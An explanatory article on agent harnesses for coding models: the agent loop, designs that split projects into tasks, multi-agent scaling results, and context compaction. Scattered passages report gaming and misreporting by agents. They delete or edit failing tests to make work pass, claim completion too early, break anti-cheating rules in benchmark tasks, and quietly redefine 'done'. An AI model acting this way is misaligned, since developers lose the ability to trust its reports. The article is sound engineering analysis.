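# Agent harnesses: breaking large projects into tasks that AI models can carry out

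## What is an agent harness, and why might it matter economically?

An agent harness is the software around a large language model that lets the model carry out work as well as write about it. The model is a trained network, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, govern what it writes. The harness is everything else: the instructions, the tools, the code that selects which text the model receives, the task lists, the checks on results and the permissions. An agent is a model running inside a harness, choosing actions and receiving their results in a loop. Older papers call the harness a scaffold. Two of the best-known harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are tools for programmers. Most of the evidence about harnesses also comes from programming, because a computer can test code easily.

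### One small job, step by step

Suppose a programmer starts a harness in a web application's folder and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows this example from start to finish. The tests are small programs that run the code in auth.ts and check that it does what it should.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt, the text for the first call to the model. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the programmer's request. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that Codex also includes the current folder, the folders open for writing, and when to ask the user for permission. The model can then write a message to the user or request a tool call, which is a short structured record with the name of a tool and its arguments. Here it requests the command-line tool with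 the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The command has not run yet, because the model can only produce text.

Next the harness decides whether to act on the request. *Components of A Coding Agent*, in which Raschka builds a minimal harness, lists four checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the action needs the user's approval, and whether the file path is inside the project. The user can settle many of these cases in advance, for instance by approving all `npm` commands and blocking another tool. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the usual starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code has a classifier review most actions in the background and block the risky ones without asking the user. If the harness refuses a request, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or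 reports that it could not proceed.

If the request passes, the harness runs the tests as an ordinary process, adds the output (three failures, in Anthropic's example) to the prompt, and calls the model again. With the failures in its context, the model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of the matching test file. On the third call, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, it writes a sentence saying it has fixed the bug and makes no tool call, so the loop ends.

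Each call to the model, together with the action that the harness then performs, is one step. Anthropic calls this a turn, but Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to the final message, which can include hundreds of tool calls. The basic loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the tests pass, and the closing sentence is model output like any other. Developers have to add a separate check if they want the harness to require a passing test run before it accepts "done".

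The model also has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) puts it, so the harness has to supply the history again at every step. That history grows, but it has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Resending it also costs money. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 200,000, and the hundred calls together carry about 10 million, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching avoids much of this cost. When a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and Bolin says that the cost of running the model then grows linearly. These limits matter little for a job of four steps, but the history of a project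 of several thousand steps will not fit in the window at all.

### What the weights contribute and what the harness contributes

In the example, the decision to run the tests first, the diagnosis and the fix all came from the model's weights. The harness provided the means to do any of this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent research, divides the harness's contribution into six parts.

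| Part of the harness | What it does in the test-fixing job |
|---|---|
| Observation | Turns the output of the test run into text for the model |
| Context | Selects the instructions, files and earlier messages for each call |
| Control | Calls the model again after each result and ends the loop |
| Action | Turns the request for `npm test` into a running process |
| State | Stores the conversation and the edited files |
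| Verification and governance | Applies tests, permissions and spending limits |

The division between model and harness is less clear in practice. Developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model's weights, as Guo and colleagues describe, and some of that training is suited to a specific harness. Raschka gives the example of OpenAI, which kept a separate GPT-5.3-Codex alongside the ordinary GPT-5.3. Moving a model to a different harness may therefore also take it out of the setting it was trained for, which complicates any comparison meant to isolate the harness's effect.

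Authors do not agree on what "harness" means either. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, gives the widest definition: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Hugging Face describes this use alongside a narrower one, in which the harness is only the part that calls the model, handles the tool calls and decides when to stop, while the instructions and tool descriptions count as scaffolding. Bolin treats "agent" and "harness" as synonyms. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, keeps the wide sense but separates the harness built into a coding product from an outer one, which users add with their own instruction files, tests and code-analysis tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an evaluation harness is different software, which gives test problems to an agent and grades the results.

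So when someone reports that a better harness helped, the improvement may have come from the loop, a paragraph of instructions or the project's own test suite. The wide sense of "harness" is more useful for economic questions because it covers everything a customer can change without retraining the model.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of dividing work among limited solvers is older than today's agents. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI proposed iterated amplification, a training method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the combined answers become training data for the next model. The research group Ought studied whether people can solve a hard problem by passing small pieces of it to helpers who each see little of the whole, a closely related approach called factored cognition. Both projects aimed to get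 trustworthy help from AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly, not to provide cheap labour. The agent loop took shape with ReAct (2022), a prompting method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions whose results it then reads. AutoGPT (2023), an open-source program, ran GPT-4 in such a loop and had it generate its own subtasks. SWE-agent (2024) focused on designing the interface, meaning the commands through which a model searches and edits code. Commercial coding agents followed in 2025, including Claude Code and, in April, the command-line version of Codex.

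The phrase "harness engineering" spread in February 2026. On the 5th, the software developer Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, used it for his habit of changing an agent's instructions or building it a tool whenever it makes a mistake, so that it does not repeat the mistake. He said he did not know whether the industry already had a term for this. Six days later, OpenAI published Lopopolo (2026), *Harness engineering*, about a product whose code came entirely from agents. Böckeler, in a first memo, *Harness Engineering* (2026), noticed that the post's text uses the word "harness" only once, and wondered whether the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, instead credits Trivedy with coining the phrase. Bolin had already used the word "harness" on its own in January.

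### The economic argument

The case for expecting money from all this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models succeed more often on short, bounded tasks than on long ones.
2. Much paid work comes as long projects.
3. People or programs can cut many of those projects into bounded tasks with checkable results.
4. Orchestration (cutting up the project, handing out the tasks, checking the results and joining them) could therefore draw more value from a model that already exists.

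Much of a harness's appeal is that its owner can change it without retraining the model. A mistake in what a model sees during training means training it again, as Hugging Face points out, whereas in a deployed agent the same material is only text, so the owner can change the prompt and redeploy. If the argument holds, a firm can get more out of a fixed model, one whose weights stay the same, without waiting for the next one.

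How success falls with the length of a task is something researchers can measure, and the usual measure is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

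*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The horizon is shorter if we require a higher success rate. With *h* at two hours and *β* at 1, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of half an hour or less. All these times are how long a person would take, and the agent may take much more or much less time.

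A falling curve would support the first premise, but it would not be quite enough for the argument, because it compares separate tasks of different lengths rather than pieces of one project. Half an hour's work cut out of a two-month project may depend on decisions made elsewhere in the project that the agent has never seen, so it could easily be harder than a free-standing task of the same length. Hashimoto's experience is encouraging. He made himself do his own work twice, once by hand and once with an agent, and then advised using separate, clear tasks instead of one enormous session. But he is one expert, working on code he knew well, and could choose sensible places to divide the work.

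The claim about paid work probably holds for building a product or auditing a company. The relevant quantity is the share of labour spending that goes to projects like these. Someone who answers forty unrelated customer queries a day already has short, bounded tasks, so orchestration adds little. Testing the premise properly would take data on how long pieces of work last and how much they depend on each other, which a list of occupations doesn't provide.

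The premise about cutting up and checking work looks strongest in software, partly because programmers organised their work that way long before agents arrived. They keep a project in a repository, a shared store of its files with the history of every change. A programmer alters the project by opening a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Lopopolo's team broke larger goals into smaller building blocks and had agents open the pull requests.

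Coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring, depend on the same structure. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, gives the agent GitHub issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes) from popular Python repositories, along with the code. A program then runs the repository's tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The agent's pass rate is the share of problems it solves. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so the pass rate reflects both. Because somebody had already broken the work into tasks and supplied the tests, the pass rate is little evidence of whether an agent could have broken down the work itself.

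Checks get worse quickly outside software. Anthropic contrasts code, which either runs or doesn't, with research, where experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive and where a market scan has to meet a different standard than a scientific report. Böckeler argues that even in software, no automatic check can establish correctness if nobody clearly specified what they wanted. In April 2026, she was also unconvinced by the common practice of relying on tests that the AI had written itself. These limits matter because splitting a project into pieces does not by itself make the pieces correct. The gain has to come from catching a bad piece early enough to redo it, so without a usable check the project may be no more reliable than before.

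The four lines also leave out the cost of orchestration. Somebody has to divide the work, write the tests and deal with the pieces that fail, and every retry means more calls to the model. Orchestration is worthwhile only if the extra finished work is worth more than the additional computing and human attention. That balance could differ a lot between a firm that already has a thorough test suite and one that would have to write one first.

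## How is a large project broken into tasks a model can carry out?

A coding model can fail on a large project even when it writes many of the parts well. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, gave an example in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). He wanted an agent to build a web browser, so he had Claude Opus 4.5 write a detailed plan and then kept telling it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details, and reported success long before it had a browser. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic's Applied AI team, describes a related fault in which an agent starts on too much at once, then leaves a feature half-built or fills its context window before it reaches a usable stopping point.

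Harness developers use three main designs, all for software projects. The designs differ in who divides the project into tasks, how early they do it, and how many agents work at the same time.

### A list of features, one per session

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* introduced a design with two kinds of session. Suppose a user asks for a copy of Slack, the workplace chat program. The first session, called the initializer, turns the request into a file of features, each with a test and a flag for whether the test passes. It also sets up a repository, a file for progress notes, and a script that starts the application.

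In a sample list entry from Prabaker and Wilson, the feature is that a user can send a message in a channel. To test it, the agent opens a channel, submits a message, checks whether it appears, then reloads the page and checks again. The flag starts as "false", and drawing a message box on the screen isn't enough to change it.

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress notes, starts the application and runs a quick test that the existing parts still work.
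2. It picks exactly one feature that doesn't pass yet.
3. It writes the code and tries the feature in a real browser, using a program that can click and type.
4. If the feature works, it saves the new version in the repository and changes the flag.
5. If other features remain, the harness starts a new session, which has an empty context window and relies on the files.

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) says a developer can build a simple version of this in an evening. One such version, which programmers call the Ralph loop, is a short script that picks the next unfinished item, calls an agent, runs the tests and records what happened. The list is useful only if the agent leaves the tests alone. Osmani notes that Anthropic's instructions forbid the agent to remove or edit tests, because agents commonly delete a failing test to make the problem go away. Anthropic also stored the list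 as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite that than ordinary text, though neither measure makes tampering impossible.

The bigger weakness is that the initializer decides everything before there is any code to look at. It could list hundreds of features, and Wilson says later sessions then had to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

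In March 2026, Anthropic published a second design that divides the work among three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification for the whole product. A generator, the worker in this design, builds the product in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator tests the result of each sprint.

The planner describes what the product should do and only outlines the technical design. The developer worried that if the planner specified fine technical details and got one wrong, the mistake would spread into everything built afterwards. For example, the planner might choose a format for saved levels before anyone had built a level editor, and that format might turn out to be one that could not store moving platforms. The editor, the game and the export function would all follow the format, so correcting it later would mean changing all three.

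A feature description such as "users can edit levels" is too vague to test, so before writing any code for a sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator objects if the scope is too large, the tests are weak or the proposal overlooks unusual cases. They exchange text files until they agree on what counts as done, and the developer calls this agreement a sprint contract. The generator then builds the feature, and the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and uses it as a customer would. It grades the sprint on several criteria, and if any score is below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults to fix. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning before it stopped approving poor work.

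The developer's main example was a one-sentence request for a program for making old-fashioned 2D video games, with editors for levels and characters, a way to define how things behave, and a mode for playing the result. The developer gave the request to Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once as a single agent and once in the full harness. In the harness, the planner expanded the sentence into a specification of 16 features in ten sprints, adding animation, sound, an AI assistant for designing levels, and links for sharing finished games. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 test criteria.

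The single agent's program looked plausible until the developer tried to play a game. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the keyboard, because the code that defined them did not connect properly to the code that ran the game. The program from the full harness had a better layout and richer editors, and its games worked, although a character overlapped with the platform it landed on and one level had a wall too high to jump.

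This improvement was expensive. Prabaker and Wilson put the harness run at about six hours and $200. Anthropic describes that as more than 20 times the cost of the single-agent run, which would therefore have cost less than $10. The single-agent run was presumably also much shorter.

It is hard to know what the extra money bought. The developer compared only one run of each setup, and both designed the harness and judged the results. The budgets also differed greatly. For $200, the developer could have run the single agent twenty times and kept the best program, or had one agent test and repair its work for hours. Without such a comparison, we can't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of spending more on it. I expect the evaluator accounts for much of the difference, because pressing an arrow key reveals the single agent's worst fault within seconds.

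The two agents weren't building the same thing either, because the planner had made the project larger. The developer later removed the sprints for a stronger model, Opus 4.6, but kept the planner because without it the generator built an application with fewer features. So part of the planner's value came from enlarging the project, apart from how it divided the work.

### Planners and many workers

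Both of Anthropic's designs have one agent building at a time. Cursor wanted hundreds working at once, because a single agent would have taken too long to build a complete browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin explained that the team first avoided planning because it isn't obvious at the start how best to divide a large project. All the agents had equal status, and each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry. The team put a lock on the file so that only one agent could write to it at a time and no two would claim the same task.

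Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor replaced the lock with a simpler rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That system broke less often, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. A large change was more likely to conflict with another agent's work, and no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole. The agents worked for long periods without real progress.

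The team next tried arranging agents in a hierarchy. In one version, according to Lin, a planner laid out the entire approach, an executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge then decided whether to run another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when workers discovered a problem. Cursor then merged the planner into the executor so that the executor could replan at any time. That one agent had to explore the code, hand out tasks, review and merge the results, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim completion too early.

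In the design that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It examines the repository and creates specific tasks. If an area is large enough, the root planner starts a subplanner for it, and the subplanner can start others. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, without talking to other workers. It then reports to its planner what it did, where it departed from the task, and any concerns. The planner can use these reports when it writes the next tasks.

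Lin's January account also includes a judge, which decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started afresh. In February he described a system with only planners and workers, and said the team had dropped the judge in an intermediate version to keep things simple. Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

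This history is an engineer's account of successive versions, and the models and instructions changed along the way. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes Cursor's next test, which was better controlled because it compared an old and a new version of the system with the same models, task and time limit. The task was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old version passed 11% to 77%.

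With xAI's Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, the old version had more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashing changes by agents to the same code) before Cursor paused it within two hours. The new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old version also spread its code over 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database query language. Lin attributes this to planners that had no information about each other and built the same thing twice. The remedy included a rule that planners make the design decisions themselves and never delegate two areas of work that involve deciding the same question. The new version's code ended up in nine packages. However, Cursor had also changed much else, including the version control system, the reviews and the handling of merge conflicts, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work better.

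Dividing a project can also make it cheaper, the opposite of what happened with the game maker, because a firm can use a different model for each role. In the cheapest SQLite run, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own inexpensive model, did the work, for a total of $1,339. A run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. Both runs eventually passed the whole test suite. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Opus 4.8 on its own cost $5,153, though Cursor graded that run only informally.

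The savings depend on the planner as well as the price of the workers. When Anthropic's Fable 5 planned for Composer, the planning cost slightly less than it did with Opus, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the total cost rose to $2,234. These figures come from single runs by a company that sells Composer, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

### Where to cut

A task suits an agent when it depends on few other tasks, has a stable interface with them, is easy to check, and is small enough for the model to finish reliably.

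The first consideration is how much the tasks depend on each other. In a game maker, the character editor and the level editor may need to agree on little more than how to store a character. Two agents could build them at once, or one agent could build them in turn without rereading everything. If we instead gave one agent the level editor's buttons and another the code behind them, each would depend on almost every choice the other made. Cursor saw the benefit of reducing dependencies when a later browser run split the code from one large block into many self-contained packages. Lin says that agents then spent far less time waiting for the code to compile, and that the system worked several times faster.

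An interface is whatever one piece has to know about another, such as a function's name or a file's format. The single agent's game maker failed at an interface. These faults are easy to miss because each side can look fine on its own. In the harness run, the evaluator found that the server matched web requests in the wrong order, and Prabaker says the tests of individual units had passed. In Cursor's newer system, agents record shared decisions in design documents, and code that relies on a decision contains a reference that the compiler checks. When an interface has to change, an agent may alter central code and leave a comment explaining why, and the resulting compiler errors lead other agents to the comment.

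A check that is easy to run lets the harness decide whether to accept a piece of work or try again. Browsers are unusually well suited to this because web standards already have collections of tests, called conformance suites. The software developer Simon Willison calls these suites the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Where no tests exist, someone has to define success, and Osmani considers it the most valuable step in a long run to write that definition down before the agent starts. Otherwise the agent can quietly redefine "done" as it works.

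Some pieces are small and separate but still hard to check. Anthropic's developer also had the harness build a program for composing music. The evaluator could operate the controls, but Claude can't hear. Prabaker reports that the people who listened thought the music was poor.

The right size for a piece depends on what the model can do and what each extra piece costs. The time-horizon curve from the previous section gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a project would take a person *T* hours, and we cut it into pieces of *t* hours. With *β* = 1, an attempt at one piece succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is the model's 50% horizon. If a perfect check catches every failure and each new attempt is independent, a piece takes 1 + *t*/*h* attempts on average. Let *c* be the cost of specifying, checking and joining one piece, expressed in hours of work. The total is then

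*W* = *T*(1 + *t*/*h* + *c*/*t*)

Larger pieces waste more work on failed attempts (the *t*/*h* term), while smaller pieces add more overhead (the *c*/*t* term). Total work is lowest when *t* = √(*hc*). With a horizon of two hours and an overhead of 15 minutes, the best length for a piece is about 42 minutes. An eight-hour project then takes the equivalent of about 14 hours of work, compared with about 40 if the agent keeps attempting the whole project until it succeeds. If the horizon becomes four times as long, the best length only doubles.

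In real projects, an agent that fails at a piece may fail again for the same reason, and no check is perfect. Overhead also rises with the number of pieces, because more of them have to fit together. Ten pieces form 45 pairs that might need to be coordinated, and twenty form 190, though good interfaces make this unnecessary for most pairs.

Planners also need help finding the right size. Lin noticed that telling a planner to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious plans.

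Anthropic and Cursor differ more in when they add detail to a task than in how much detail they think it needs. Anthropic's planner deliberately leaves out technical detail, and its agents settle that detail in a contract just before each sprint. Cursor's planners write tasks throughout the project, using the latest code and the workers' reports. Lin argues that cheap workers do well once a strong planner has given them explicit, detailed instructions. In both systems, an agent makes the detailed decisions when it can see the code they will affect. The initializer could not do this for its hundreds of features.

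### When more agents help

A divided project doesn't need several agents working at once, as the feature list shows. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested the effect of adding agents. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on four benchmarks, a total of 180 configurations. The current version of the paper adds two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260.

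One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system puts their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a lead agent hands out work and combines the results.
- **Decentralized:** the agents discuss the problem with each other and try to reach agreement.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, but the others can also talk among themselves.

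Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools and a matched computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share roughly the budget that a single agent had to itself. The centralized team is the closest to the planner-and-worker designs. Its average results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
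| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Decentralized teams did 9.2% better than single agents on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6% better on Workbench. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the effect of using a team was close to zero.

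Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to explain the contrast. In financial analysis, one agent can study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, before the lead agent combines their findings. A single agent has to go through these sources one at a time and covers less. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Discussing them used up budget that the actual work needed.

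This explanation makes sense, but it rests mainly on two benchmarks that also differ in other ways. The researchers also propose a threshold above which adding agents tends to hurt, which is when a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold predicted the outcome for 94% of the model-and-benchmark pairs in the two later additions. It is less certain than an exact number suggests, because when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, they classed the statistical interaction used to calculate it as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. Workbench is also an exception, since a single agent did well there and decentralized teams still did slightly better.

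Their formula for choosing an arrangement picked the best one for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it. Those configurations came from the same benchmarks, so a firm can't infer from this figure how well the formula would work on its own projects. In the earlier version, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarised for Google in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, the formula explained about half of the variation in scores. That share fell to 37% in the version with six benchmarks.

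Google's summary also highlights the finding that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized ones. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Larger teams spend more of their budget on coordination. Kim and colleagues found that the number of exchanges grew faster than the number of agents, and their fitted curve implies about 157 exchanges for a team of ten, compared with 7 for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. That measure is a poor guide to the best team size, because total token use kept rising and doesn't measure how much work was finished. Cursor's hundreds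 of workers avoid much of this coordination by reporting only to a planner.

The Google and MIT results don't rule out such large systems, because the study tested much smaller tasks. Its average budget was 4,800 tokens per trial, while Cursor's cheapest SQLite run used 2.6 billion, according to The Decoder, more than half a million times as many. One agent could attempt any task in the study in a single session, so the losses came from dividing work that didn't need to be divided. A project that exceeds the context window has to be split, whether one agent takes the pieces in turn or many take them at once.

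## How does an agent keep track of a project larger than its context window?

When a harness spreads a project over several sessions, an agent may discover in one session that the tests only run with a certain database setting. Unless it records this in a file, it will have to discover it again in the next session. Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

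One long session has no such gaps, but its early instructions lose influence as text builds up. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this context rot. The more tokens the window holds, the less accurately a model recalls any particular piece of information in it. One cause is that a model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs and each pair gets less attention. Another is that the model was trained mostly on short sequences. The decline is gradual, and it is smaller in some models than in others.

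An agent can break a rule that is still in its context window. In an example from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, a project rule requires the agent to store login tokens only in a protected kind of cookie, never in the browser's localStorage. The rule is easy to follow while it is almost the only text in the window. Then someone asks how login works, and the agent adds a long security guide, code search results, several files and a failing test log to the window. Later in the same session, it creates a "remember me" checkbox and writes the token to localStorage. A larger window would not have helped, because the rule was still there. A rule's position in the window can also matter. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the window than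 at the start, where project rules usually go.

### What it costs to resend the history

Suppose a harness sends a fixed preamble of *P* tokens at every step, containing the instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds *a* tokens to the history. Step *k* then reads *P* + *a*(*k* − 1) tokens, and a run of *n* steps reads

*nP* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

With *a* = 1,000 and a preamble of 1,000 tokens, an agent reads about 9.9 million tokens over 140 steps. With a preamble of 17,000 tokens, it reads about 6.7 million if the extra instructions let it finish in 100 steps. The longer preamble reduces the total as long as the agent finishes in fewer than about 125 steps.

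Splitting the 140 steps into two fresh sessions of 70 reduces the total to about 5 million tokens, because the second session doesn't resend the first one's history. The handoff adds some tokens back. If the second session starts with 2,000 tokens of notes and needs ten extra steps to work out where the first one stopped, the total is about 5.9 million.

Caching lowers the price of most of these tokens. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that uncached input costs roughly five to six times as much as cached input for the models studied. If cached tokens cost a fifth of the full price, the 140-step run costs as much as 2.1 million full-price tokens, and the two 70-step sessions as much as 1.1 million before adding the handoff. Caching therefore cuts the bill by almost 80%, and splitting the run still roughly halves what remains. Bolin's point about linear growth with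 caching applies to the model's computation, but the provider still charges for every cached token at every step. Nguyen and colleagues find that cached tokens are the largest expense in a long session.

Editing an old message breaks the cache from that point on, so the provider must reprocess everything after it at full price. If cached tokens cost a fifth as much as new ones, resending 150,000 cached tokens costs the same as sending 30,000 new ones. Trimming the history to its latest 40,000 tokens at every step could therefore cost more than leaving 150,000 tokens alone, so it is usually cheaper to let the history grow and cut it rarely.

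### Compaction

Compaction is the usual way to make that cut. When the history approaches a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the window, the harness has the model summarise the work so far. The summary replaces the earlier messages, and the same session continues. Anthropic says that Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leave out redundant tool output. Claude Code then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

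The model has to write the summary before it knows what it will need later, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. In ordinary summaries, exact numbers, exceptions and unusual cases tend to disappear first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gives the example of a summary that correctly says the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes, but omits the concentration required for each, which a researcher would need to compare them. A second compaction summarises the first summary along with the newer messages, so it can't restore anything the first one left out.

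In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how and when the OpenCode harness compacted the history of agents that were reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, were nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, the score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction began early.

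The summaries nevertheless lost important instructions. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's instructions were to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

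Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They think benchmarks don't reveal this loss because an agent can recover the state of the work from its files, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. The exact rates are uncertain because a model judged which instructions were kept. It put the overall loss at 19%, while a judge from a different model family put it at 24.5%. The difference between the categories is large enough that it is probably real.

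A harness can save the full history before compacting it, but the agent has to recognize that something is missing before it will look there. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a permanent log of each session outside the context window, from which the harness can retrieve earlier events. When Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file and told the agent where it was, no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the research papers. A possible reason, suggested by Nguyen and colleagues, is that models treat a mostly correct summary as complete and don't return to the original files. Of the harnesses compared in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), only Google's Gemini CLI prompts the model to check its new summary for missing information.

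Nguyen and colleagues instead compact the context without summarizing it. In one set of runs, the results of tool calls made up 56% of the context and the calls themselves 28%. Their method deletes results longer than 500 characters but keeps a short record of each call so that the agent can repeat it. It keeps the task description in full and shortens the model's reasoning without rewording it. At the next compaction, the harness discards the previous compacted block, so no text is compacted twice.

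On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% with this method and a limit of 16,000 tokens. It solved 55.5% with ordinary summaries at the same limit and 59.2% with its full history. The 2.2-point gain over the full history is within the variation between runs. The method loses a decision made two compactions ago unless the original task included it, the agent has repeated it since, or a file records it.

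### Context resets and handoff files

A context reset ends the session and starts a new one with only the task and the notes written in the old session. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model would finish its work early when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context window, which its developers call "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this behavior, because the same session continued, but starting a new session did. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behavior, so Anthropic dropped the resets. Resets also remove accumulated clutter, but each new session needs time and tokens to read the notes, and the notes may leave out something important.

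In Anthropic's feature-list harness, the progress notes can record what a session tried and abandoned, which the version history rarely shows. The version history lets the next session see exactly what changed and restore an earlier version. But if an agent spends an hour on a software library that turns out not to support the required file format, the saved changes may show only the library it eventually chose. The next session could try the first library again unless the notes record why it failed.

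Changes of plan also belong in the notes. Thoughtworks describes a user who says halfway through a project, "drop the invoice export; ship token rotation only." A summary may preserve the original plan better than this correction, and the agent then reports success on the wrong job. Thoughtworks recommends writing each correction into the plan file that the next session will read.

The same method works outside programming. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept its own maps and a tally of how far each creature was from its training target. After a reset, it read these notes and continued a training sequence lasting several hours.

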